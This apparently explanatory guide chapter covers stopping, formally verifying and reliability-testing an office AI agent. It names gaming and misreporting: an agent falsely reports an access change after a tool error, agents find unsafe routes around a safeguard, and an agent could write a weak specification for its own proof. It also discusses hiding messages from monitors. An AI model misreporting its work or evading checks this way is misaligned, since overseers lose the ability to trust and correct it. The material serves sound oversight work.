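Zhu and Wang propose that every service refuse new work under the old permission and account for everything it accepted earlier. In their tests, an already scheduled action still went through after cancelling alone, but a block at the receiving service stopped it. If a service gives no usable answer, their system reports the result as indeterminate rather than assuming the work has stopped. A small firm cannot make its mail provider support this scheme, but an employee can check the outbox and the payment account.

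### Leaving work in a safe condition

Stopping a system can cause harm. Perez notes that an escalator's emergency stop can injure riders, and that an abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause a runaway reaction, so operators shut such plants down in a fixed order. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez finds that such rules rarely specify what that state is.

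Suppose the owner kills the office agent's process after it refunds $60 for a kettle but before it records the refund. In its next session, the agent may find no record and pay again. A restart alone can also repeat an action. Khan found that LangGraph, one of the six frameworks, restarts a step from the beginning when it resumes after an approval, repeating any action already taken in that step.

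A controlled stop avoids most of this. The monitor first blocks new actions, and the harness waits for the current one to finish and records the result. The harness then lists the unfinished tasks and any promises to customers so an employee can take them over. After that, the owner cancels the jobs and revokes the credentials. But if the agent is sending customer data to strangers, the owner should cut its access immediately and sort out the unfinished work afterwards.

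The owner may not need to stop the agent completely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists milder interventions, including narrowing an agent's permissions and deferring an action until a condition is met. The office agent could keep reading mail and drafting replies while employees check and send them. Customers would still get answers, but if the fault is a false note in the agent's memory, the drafts will repeat the error and employees will have to notice it.

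## Proving an agent safe in advance

Monitors, approvals and stop controls work while the agent is running. The owner of the kitchen-equipment firm might prefer a proof, before the agent starts, that it will keep its promises whatever customers write or the model outputs. No method can provide such a proof for every possible agent, but an owner can still prove some useful statements about an agent by restricting what it can do.

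### What a proof has to contain

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components for proving an agent safe. A world model describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the agent meets the specification in every case the world model allows, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

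For the refund promise, all three are short if we exclude refunds that a person approves. In the world model, each order's refund total starts at zero and changes only when the refund function forwards a request. The specification is that no total exceeds $200. If an order's total is *t* and the agent asks to refund *r*, the function forwards the request only if *t* + *r* ≤ 200.

The argument is by induction. The total starts within the limit. If it is within the limit before a request, the function either blocks the request, leaving the total unchanged, or forwards it, making the new total *t* + *r*, which is at most 200. The limit therefore holds after any number of requests. The argument requires no assumptions about the language model, which may request any refund.

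Proving that the agent will never tell a customer that a dangerous kettle is safe would require a specification that defines a dangerous kettle and an argument that covers every email the model could write. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", because even a small model is far too large for verification tools. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and says that the approach does not try to prove anything about large models themselves. The proofs concern the system that the models' outputs have to pass through.

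### Rice's theorem

Suppose the office agent may also write and run small scripts, for example to compile a monthly sales report. The owner wants a checker that reads each script and decides whether it will ever issue a refund. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out a checker that always answers and is always right. By the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

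The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose an algorithm *D* could do this for every program and input. Someone could then write a program *G* that takes another program's text, uses *D* to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite of what *D* predicts. Given its own text, *G* stops exactly when *D* predicts that it will run forever. *D* is therefore wrong about *G*, so no such algorithm exists.

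For any program *M* and input *w*, we can write a script that simulates *M* on *w*, without letting *M* reach the payment service, and then refunds $50. The script issues the refund exactly when *M* stops on *w*. A checker that could decide, for every script, whether it issues a refund would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The same construction works for any other property the theorem covers. If a program that runs forever and does nothing has the property, the script runs a program that lacks it in place of the refund; otherwise, the script runs one that has it. Whether the script has the property then depends on whether *M* stops.

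The theorem applies to what a program does, not to how its text is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which is easy to decide. A checker can also find out whether a script contains the refund command. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program, as in the proof about the refund function. As with the question of whether an agent can gain new permissions, the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every case.

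### The finite-rulebook theorem

A checker with no time limit that may leave some programs undecided could in principle do more. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies how much more. In its setup, an AI assistant submits programs to a gatekeeper, which consults one rulebook of permitted programs and one of forbidden programs. Each rulebook is finite but may cover infinitely many programs. Each program it covers must have a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, if the rule forbids refunds and a script issues one at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate that the script breaks the rule, because the gatekeeper can run the script for that many steps and observe the refund.

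The theorem assumes that the programming language can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory; that the rules concern only a program's observable behavior; and that every verdict needs a certificate. For each of three rules, Pérez-Acle then asks whether a rulebook could cover all the programs that break the rule, or all those that obey it.

| Rule | Can certificates cover every program that breaks it? | Can they cover every program that obeys it? |
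|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret value is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The first row follows from the script that simulates *M*. A certificate that the script never issues a refund would also certify that *M* never stops. If such certificates existed for every program that runs forever, a computer could solve the halting problem by running the program while searching for a certificate. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from Alfonseca and colleagues' 2021 paper on containing superintelligence and extends the analysis to the other two rules.

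Under the secrecy rule, two runs that have published the same output so far may differ later. If one run has published something that the other has not, the other may just be slower. Under the third rule, a program that has answered every customer so far may fail to answer the next one, and a program that has not answered yet may still answer.

Even short, readable programs can be hard to prove safe. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote.

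A second theorem gives the general reason. Certificates can cover every program in a category exactly when a finite record of what a program has done is enough to place it there, and a computer can list all such records. "Asks for approval before changing anything" can be certified because nothing a program does later can undo having asked first, but rules containing "never" or "always eventually" cannot be.

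Adding more rules will not let a correct rulebook certify every safe program. For any rulebook that makes no mistakes, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify and that is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking code. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A correct rulebook cannot contain that certificate, so the program never performs the action and is safe. If somebody adds a rule to cover this program, there will be another safe program that the longer rulebook cannot certify.

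A time limit makes every rule decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit. But a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that comes before the limit is wrong. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program for each of eight checkers, and only the checker that used the whole time was right.

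### An operator who may refuse safe scripts

The owner does not have to run every safe program. Let *P* be the set of all programs that obey the rule, *O* the set the gatekeeper has to admit, and *A* the set it does admit. The gatekeeper works if *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet this condition exactly when an algorithm can decide membership in some set that contains *O* and is contained in *P*.

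For the office agent, *O* could be the scripts that fill in a fixed report template, and *A* all scripts that do not contain the refund command. The gatekeeper then only has to search each script's text for that command. This check is sound as long as a script cannot assemble the command from pieces while it runs, or start another program that issues refunds. The gatekeeper will refuse some harmless scripts, such as one that contains the command but never runs it, and the agent will have to rewrite them.

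Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider had already covered the case *O* = *P* in 2006, according to Pérez-Acle. They showed that a check before a program runs can enforce exactly those rules for which an algorithm can always decide whether a program obeys. They also showed that halting monitors can enforce only rules whose violations some procedure can eventually detect. Pérez-Acle adds the distinction between programs that the gatekeeper must admit and programs that it may but need not admit. Existing systems use this freedom. The Linux kernel's verifier for extension programs, for example, rejects every program it cannot prove safe.

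The theorem therefore limits only an owner who has promised to run every safe script. It does not affect the refund limit, because a refund call consists of an order number and an amount, and the function can check it with one addition and one comparison. The proof by induction does not depend on predicting the agent's behaviour over the coming year, which may be as unpredictable as any program's.

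Proving safety in advance can mean refusing many safe programs. In small models of programs, Pérez-Acle found that the crudest list for the "never" rule admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful methods, tested on the 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, settled 98.2% of cases for the "never" rule without a mistake, but only 42.6% for the secrecy rule. Results from programs this small give little indication of how many real scripts an owner would have to refuse.

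Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs. Running each one for 128 steps caught every unsafe program among those whose status was clear. Programs that pass such a test despite being unsafe are therefore rare among random programs, but a fraudster who can influence what the agent writes could produce one deliberately.

Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. No algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after a system next modifies itself, so only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate automatically. This matters for the office agent, which can edit its own memory and, by default, its own instructions. But the refund function does not change when the agent edits its notes, so the proof about that function remains valid. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that containment is possible but thinks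 it sacrifices generality, speed or exactness, though most owners would gladly accept that loss for refunds.

### A checked core that commits every change

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) takes the idea behind the refund function, which protects one number, and applies it to a whole system in a design called Agentic Redux. Each agent sees only its own part of the system's data and can only propose changes. A central component, the meta-agent, sees all the data and is the only one that can change it. It decides by checking a fixed list of invariants, without using a language model.

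This prevents clashes like the two simultaneous refunds on order 5121. In Sterling's example, two agents share a $100,000 budget. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. The core accepts the first proposal and rejects the second.

The core computes what the data would look like after the proposed change and checks the invariants on the result. If they all hold, it commits the change. Otherwise it rejects the change or passes it to a person, and it records the decision either way. Because the core checks the result, it also catches errors in the code that computes the change.

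Sterling's main theorem states that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach. The proof treats everything that models and tools return as one arbitrary sequence of data, so it also covers a model that is mistaken or that a fraudster has manipulated. The induction works as it did for refunds, with the whole set of data in place of a single total.

Sterling applies the design to billing rules for drug tests in Arizona. A patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days can have three detailed tests covered in 90 days. Suppose this patient has a detailed test on 23 March, and a cheaper test on 26 March finds opioids. The patient then moves to a tier that covers one detailed test a week, so another on 26 March, three days after the first, is not covered. A billing agent that still has the old tier would approve it. The core can apply the current rule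 because it has both the clinical and the billing data.

The theorem leaves the operator responsible for writing invariants that express the real policy and for ensuring that the harness records outside facts correctly. If an invariant does not match the policy, the system will enforce the wrong rule. The theorem also does not cover keeping the log confidential or guarantee that something good will eventually happen, such as a customer getting an answer.

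The invariants are certain to hold only if every decision a person makes on an escalated case preserves them. The proofs also assume that all activity stops until the person has decided, so work on the whole mailbox could stop while its owner is asleep.

The theorem covers the architecture, but the software that implements it can still contain bugs. Sterling therefore recommends adding a separate layer that monitors for the behaviour the proof excludes. A language model wrote about 90% of the proof appendix. Sterling found errors in earlier versions of some proofs and writes that the present ones "look good to me", which is weaker support than verification by a proof-checking program.

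For the office agent, the core could store each order's refund total and whether the owner has approved more than $200. The invariant would be "total at most $200, or approved", so a larger total that the owner approved would not violate it. Employees would also have to issue their refunds through the core. The core could also require that an email about an order go only to the customer who placed it, but it could not check whether the email is true.

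### A correct proof of the wrong rule

With this core in place, the agent could still send a customer a $300 voucher, or split one order into two and refund $200 on each, without breaking the invariant. The owner wanted to limit what a single complaint can cost the firm but wrote a rule about refunds, and the proof cannot reveal that mismatch.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and find no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for whole tasks. In one study on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, a safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions. But the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they still finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without a violation.

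On the same benchmark, Agent-C's rules about the order of events raised the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule. Both results may depend heavily on which actions the rules cover. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

To find missing rules, Sterling suggests following whatever the rules govern from start to finish and asking at each step whether the rules block everything an expert would forbid. At the firm, that means following an order from purchase to delivery, complaint and settlement. At settlement, an employee who knows the business would probably think of vouchers. This method depends on what people remember, so it does not prove that the list is complete.

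### When the environment differs from the model

Even the right rule can fail if the world model is wrong. Suppose the core accepts negative refunds, but the payment service ignores them. The agent refunds $200 and then requests a refund of −$100. The core lowers its total to $100, while the payment service does nothing. The agent can then refund another $100. The proof about the core's total is still correct, but that total is $200 and the customer has received $300.

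Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. Dickson makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars lander in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, in a passage that Ammann quotes. The lander's guarantee covered the internal correctness of the onboard software, but not the landing or a short circuit in the computer.

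Ammann replies that an incomplete model can still support a guarantee, as long as everything in it is true. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is imprecise, but it is enough to prove that nothing with a boiling point of 100 degrees will boil. The model therefore has to allow for every possibility that nobody can rule out.

The owner can apply this when the payment service does not respond to a refund request and the money may or may not have gone out. If the core counts the refund as paid until the service confirms otherwise, the limit holds in both cases, but some customers will wait for a refund that the firm could have paid at once.

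Ammann also recommends a runtime monitor that compares events with the model and switches to a safer mode if they differ. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls this an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection is too strict, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, which is what the monitor tests. But it shows that a conditional guarantee is much weaker than the word "guaranteed" suggests. At the firm, the core could compare its totals with the payment account every night and stop all refunds if they differ. This would have exposed the negative refund, but only after the customer had received the extra $100.

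### From the owner's sentence to a formula

The owner writes rules in English, but a verifier needs them as formulas. "Never refund more than $200 on an order" could become a limit on each refund or a limit on their total, and the two differ only when an order gets more than one refund. If the translation is wrong, a sound proof will show that the agent follows a rule nobody at the firm intended.

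Language models can do the translation, but they often get it wrong. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark of translations from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning, although models usually get the grammar of such languages right. This is one benchmark, and newer models may do better, but an owner who cannot read formulas has little chance of noticing a mistake.

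Ammann suggests using AI to find surprising consequences of a specification. A tool might show the owner the question "This rule allows two refunds of $150 on order 5121. Is that what you want?" The owner can answer this without reading any logic. Such questions help only when the tool picks a case where the formula differs from what the owner intended.

### Cheaper proofs

Formal proof used to require so much expert work that few firms could consider it. AI now writes machine-checked proofs of hard theorems, and the same ability applies to proofs about software. The owner does not have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a small program called a kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if one is wrong. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple notes that a proof is harder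 for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover all cases.

Verified software can also withstand real attacks. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for ARIA's research programme, cites a US military project whose verified components held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The effort needed to verify a system has grown steeply with its size, but AI could change that.

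But a kernel only checks a proof against the specification it is given. If the office agent wrote its own refund function, specification and proof, it might prove only that the refund total never goes down. The kernel would accept the proof, and the firm would have no limit on refunds. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

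### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently powerful AI should have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that tests alone cannot provide them. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

According to Dickson, as quoted by Ammann, advocates of this approach mostly believe that they can guarantee failure rates of zero for complex systems in the physical world. This misdescribes the 2024 paper, whose definition also allows a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Dickson's stronger objection is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to build a world model.

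Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that synthesize DNA should have to prove their products safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objected that this would require far more biology than anyone knows. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro answered that the machine would only have to check each sequence against a list approved by, for example, a biosafety board. Proving that a machine does this check is much easier, but the board still has to decide which sequences are safe.

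Ammann accepted that the approach suits fields with a solid scientific understanding, such as electrical grids, and that it is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of current AI to argue that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter objected that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA and others were already funding many projects that should serve as tests.

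The office agent works in both kinds of domain. Refund totals are a closed domain, and a short proof covers them, while the mailbox is an open one. A manipulated agent might also hide messages in output that looks acceptable. To limit this, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. This could work for a refund whose amount follows from a price list, but not for an email, because there are many good ways to apologize for a broken kettle.

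The research programme has since changed direction. ARIA dropped its plan to train specialized AI for this work because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for the plan went to tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA announces eight projects, with £22 million in funding, to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. The projects' targets include systems for containing AI agents, so they may provide the kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for.

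## What testing and a clean record can predict

Nobody can prove that the office agent will file emails correctly or answer complaints sensibly, so the owner has to judge this from tests and the agent's record at work. Both can support predictions about future failures, but usually weaker ones than people expect, especially for an agent with a memory.

### The rule of three

A clean test on 1,000 emails allowed the owner to put the agent's error rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, which says that after *n* independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *np* = ln 20, or about 3.

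The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The probability that this agent is below the bound also depends on how reliable such agents usually are, so it need not be 95%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how likely a system with a clean record is to keep working. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failing. By this formula, after an agent has sent 1,000 clean emails, the chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean is only 50%. An owner who already had good reasons to trust the agent could be more confident, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons, not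 from the test.

### Small failure rates over many actions

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies the formula already used for the classifier's misses, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, to safety-critical software. A failure rate of 0.1% per action gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions.

| Failure rate per action | Clean actions needed to support it | Chance of a failure in 1,000 actions | Chance of a failure in 10,000 actions |
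|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10% | 63% |
| One in a million | 3 million | 0.1% | 1% |

If the office agent takes 10,000 actions a year, it would need 300 years without a failure to support the claim that it fails at most once in a million actions.

Failures also compound within a single task. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes only 82% of such tasks. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older models on tasks of different lengths and found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts with 8 links. At a constant error rate, it would have succeeded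 in 76% of attempts with 16 links, but it succeeded in only 13%. The tasks were artificial and newer models would do better, but the result suggests that tests on short tasks are a poor guide to an agent's success on long ones.

### Failures that nobody notices

A clean record is good evidence of reliability only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and checked the database after each attempt instead of relying on the agent's report. They later examined 79,853 failed attempts by twelve models. In 81% of these attempts, the agent had called a tool that changes data and then finished normally, and in 67%, the last tool result also contained no error message. In one failed attempt, an employee asked for wider access to an internal system. The tool returned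 an error, but the agent told the employee it had updated the access.

A memory system can also break down without anyone noticing. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes "silent memory death", in which a search index or a similar component stops working properly while everyone still trusts it. The paper recommends regular health checks and alarms.

The owner can get a usable record by checking a random sample of the agent's work. If an employee compares 300 randomly chosen database changes with the original emails and finds no mistakes, then by the rule of three the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Another 3,000 unchecked changes would add almost no evidence about the error rate.

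### Runs that share a memory

The rule of three also requires independent trials. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 clean runs from ten deployments of an agent, 100 from each, each with its own memory. A false note in one memory can affect all later runs in that deployment, so runs that share a memory tend to succeed or fail together.

Survey statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs in the same deployment are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With *m* runs per deployment, *n* runs provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If *m* is 100 and ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 runs count as 1,000/10.9, or about 92, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3.3%. This adjustment is rough because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of a perfect record.

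Testing the same ten deployments for longer would hardly help. Even a million runs on them would count as fewer than 100 independent runs, while 1,000 runs spread over a hundred deployments would count as 526. The developer also cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because it contains no failures to compare.

These figures concern the average over all deployments. The kitchen-equipment firm has one agent and cares mostly about that one. That agent's record is more relevant to its future than the records of other firms' agents, but only while its memory stays similar in the ways that affect its behavior.

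Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate: chance differences between attempts at the same task, and differences between tasks. Repeating the same test emails reduces only the first. Suppose the agent always handles 90% of requests correctly and always fails at the other 10%. If the owner tests it on 25 random requests, the standard error is √(0.09/25), or 6 percentage points, whether the agent attempts each request once or a thousand times. More attempts also cannot help if the 25 requests are untypical of the firm's mail.

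### An agent that keeps changing

Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure rate and noted that a changing rate would require even more testing. Testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each point in the system's life, each time putting the system in a random state typical of that point. The office agent's state includes its memory. The owner cannot test the agent in March with the notes it will have in October, because the agent has not written them yet.

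Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measured how much a growing memory affects performance by running ten memory systems through simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions without retraining the models. The simplest search-based system kept every past conversation, but with either of two GPT models, its accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points between session 8 and session 50. Similar facts about other people increasingly crowded the right ones out of the search results. The model rarely declined to answer and more often gave somebody else's value as the sessions went on, so the agent's owner might not notice the decline.

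The researchers also replaced the model at session 30 in some runs. The search-based systems lost almost no stored facts as a result. But in a system that keeps rewriting its memory, switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the newer Haiku 5.5 added 64 percentage points to the share of stored facts lost by session 50. A provider's upgrade can therefore make an agent with a memory less reliable, even if the new model is better in general.

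Most of these tests consisted of direct questions about stored facts. Accuracy was lower when the agent needed the same fact for a task, such as writing an email to the user's gym. Quizzing the office agent about its notes may therefore make its work look better than it is.

The mix of tasks changes as well. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability depends on a product's environment as well as the product itself, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The firm's mail in December may include many messages about returned gifts, which were absent from a test in March. Fraud is harder to allow for, because a fraudster chooses the messages most likely to cause a failure, so a random sample of honest mail gives no upper bound on how often an attack will succeed.

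### Resetting, freezing and retesting

The owner can restore some of these assumptions by resetting the agent between tests. Li and colleagues restored the database before every attempt so that no attempt could affect another. For each test, the owner could load a copy of the agent's current memory, give the agent one randomly chosen email in a test environment, and then discard the changes. The rule of three then applies, but only to the agent with that memory.

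Such a test cannot find damage that builds up over many sessions. To find it, the owner would need to simulate longer periods, such as a month of mail starting from a saved memory. Each simulated month counts as one trial, because its sessions share a memory. After 30 clean months, the owner could say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 10% of months like these.

A test result stays valid for longer if the owner freezes the model version, the harness and the instruction files, though the model version can be frozen only until the provider retires it. Freezing the memory too would extend the result's validity further, but the agent could no longer learn, for example, that a customer has moved. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends tying every reported failure rate to a numbered version of the measurement procedure, instead of treating it as a property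 of the model alone.

After a change, the owner has to test again. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. They see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except another long period without failures. Results from before a small change remain relevant, but nobody knows to what degree.

Retesting is easier for an office agent than for the flight-control software that Butler and Finelli had in mind. They noted that testers can test a system very thoroughly if it receives few inputs in use and they can run those inputs much faster than they would normally arrive. The office agent receives forty emails a day. If a test takes a minute and the owner runs twenty at once, 3,000 tests take two and a half hours and cover as many emails as the agent receives in 75 days. A clean result would put the failure rate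 below 0.1%. But somebody also has to decide the right outcome for each email, which would take far longer than running the tests. The owner should choose the pass mark before the tests, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends for financial agents, so that a disappointing result does not lead to a lower standard.

### How consistent agents are

Li and colleagues gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at each of their 507 tasks. The table shows five of these models.

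| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but an owner could predict GPT-6 Astra's results more easily. GPT-6 Astra either always succeeded or always failed at three quarters of the tasks, so an owner could find out which ones it can do and keep the others for employees. Kimi-K3 solved nearly every task at least once, but only 68 every time. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts at a task are limited evidence, because the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 15%. *Bank-World* (2026), a test with banking tasks, adds that such results predict new attempts only if the attempts are independent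 and the agent's configuration stays fixed.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten versions of each type of task, with different details in each. An agent with Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.7% of all versions, but it completed all ten for only 40.6% of task types. If every version had been equally hard, it would have completed all ten for about 9% of types (0.787^10). The failures were therefore concentrated in certain types of task, which an owner could try to identify.

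Researchers largely agree that agents are inconsistent, but it is less clear how fast this is improving. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two benchmarks. They found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04, while one that succeeds in all five or fails in all five scores 1, because the measure separates consistency from ability.

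The results of Li and colleagues suggest that consistency may now be improving faster. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at nearly three times as many tasks as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6-sol, although its average score was slightly lower. Rabanser and colleagues tested neither model. Li and colleagues' results come from a single benchmark, so other kinds of work may not show the same gain.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. This matters for an agent that handles a mailbox, because customers word the same request in different ways. They argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant for someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

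### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Some systems need failure rates far lower than a firm could verify by testing. The usual requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for ten billion hours on average, or over a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

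Engineers had hoped to avoid this by fixing each fault they found and predicting the reliability of the improved program. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

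Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, they fail together once in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. The same problem arises when one language model checks another and, as Anthropic's experiment suggested, when a person checks a model.

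Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if engineers built extremely reliable software, they would not know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time. They do not conclude that such software is impossible, but they suggest designing the surrounding system so that no complex program has to be that reliable. British guidance for nuclear plants, for example, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

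The payment service's refund cap follows the same approach, but the firm has no such limit on dangerous advice about a cracked kettle.

### Forecasting rare failures

The rule of three uses very little of the information in a test, because it ignores how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates, for each test request, the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests increases. The researchers extended this trend from 900 requests to 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. After a clean test of 900 requests, the rule of three would only show that 90,000 requests are unlikely to produce more than about 300 failures.

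This method still requires test requests that resemble the later ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that such forecasts underestimated the worst result for all eleven models on a collection of toxic prompts. This can happen when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. The paper proposes fine-tuning models so that a small test predicts their worst failures better, and reports much more accurate forecasts with little or no loss of performance. A provider could do this fine-tuning, but a small firm probably could not. For the office agent, the probability for each email would also depend on the agent's memory at the time.

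### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) builds one from claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The evidence can include tests, operating data, formal proofs, and expert judgment.

To support a promise that the agent never reveals one customer's data to another, the owner could divide it into three claims: the harness identifies the sender of each email correctly, each session can read only that sender's record and memory, and the mail tool replies only to the address stored there. The owner would need tests with forged senders to support the first claim. The evidence for the other two would be the configuration and failed attempts to get around it. Writing out the argument shows the owner that its weakest point is probably the identification of senders.

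According to the paper, safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, all of which modern AI systems tend to lack. A safety case for a persistent agent therefore needs to record which versions and memory each piece of evidence applies to, and which changes would require the owner to reopen the case.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | What the owner should do |
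|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | Tests of the agent's behaviour | Repeat them from copies of the current memory |
| The agent gets a new tool or login | Arguments about what it cannot reach | Check all routes again |
| A harness update changes how the agent stores or summarizes notes | Simulations of many sessions | Run them again |
| The memory grows far beyond the size tested | Tests with the smaller memory | Test with a current copy |
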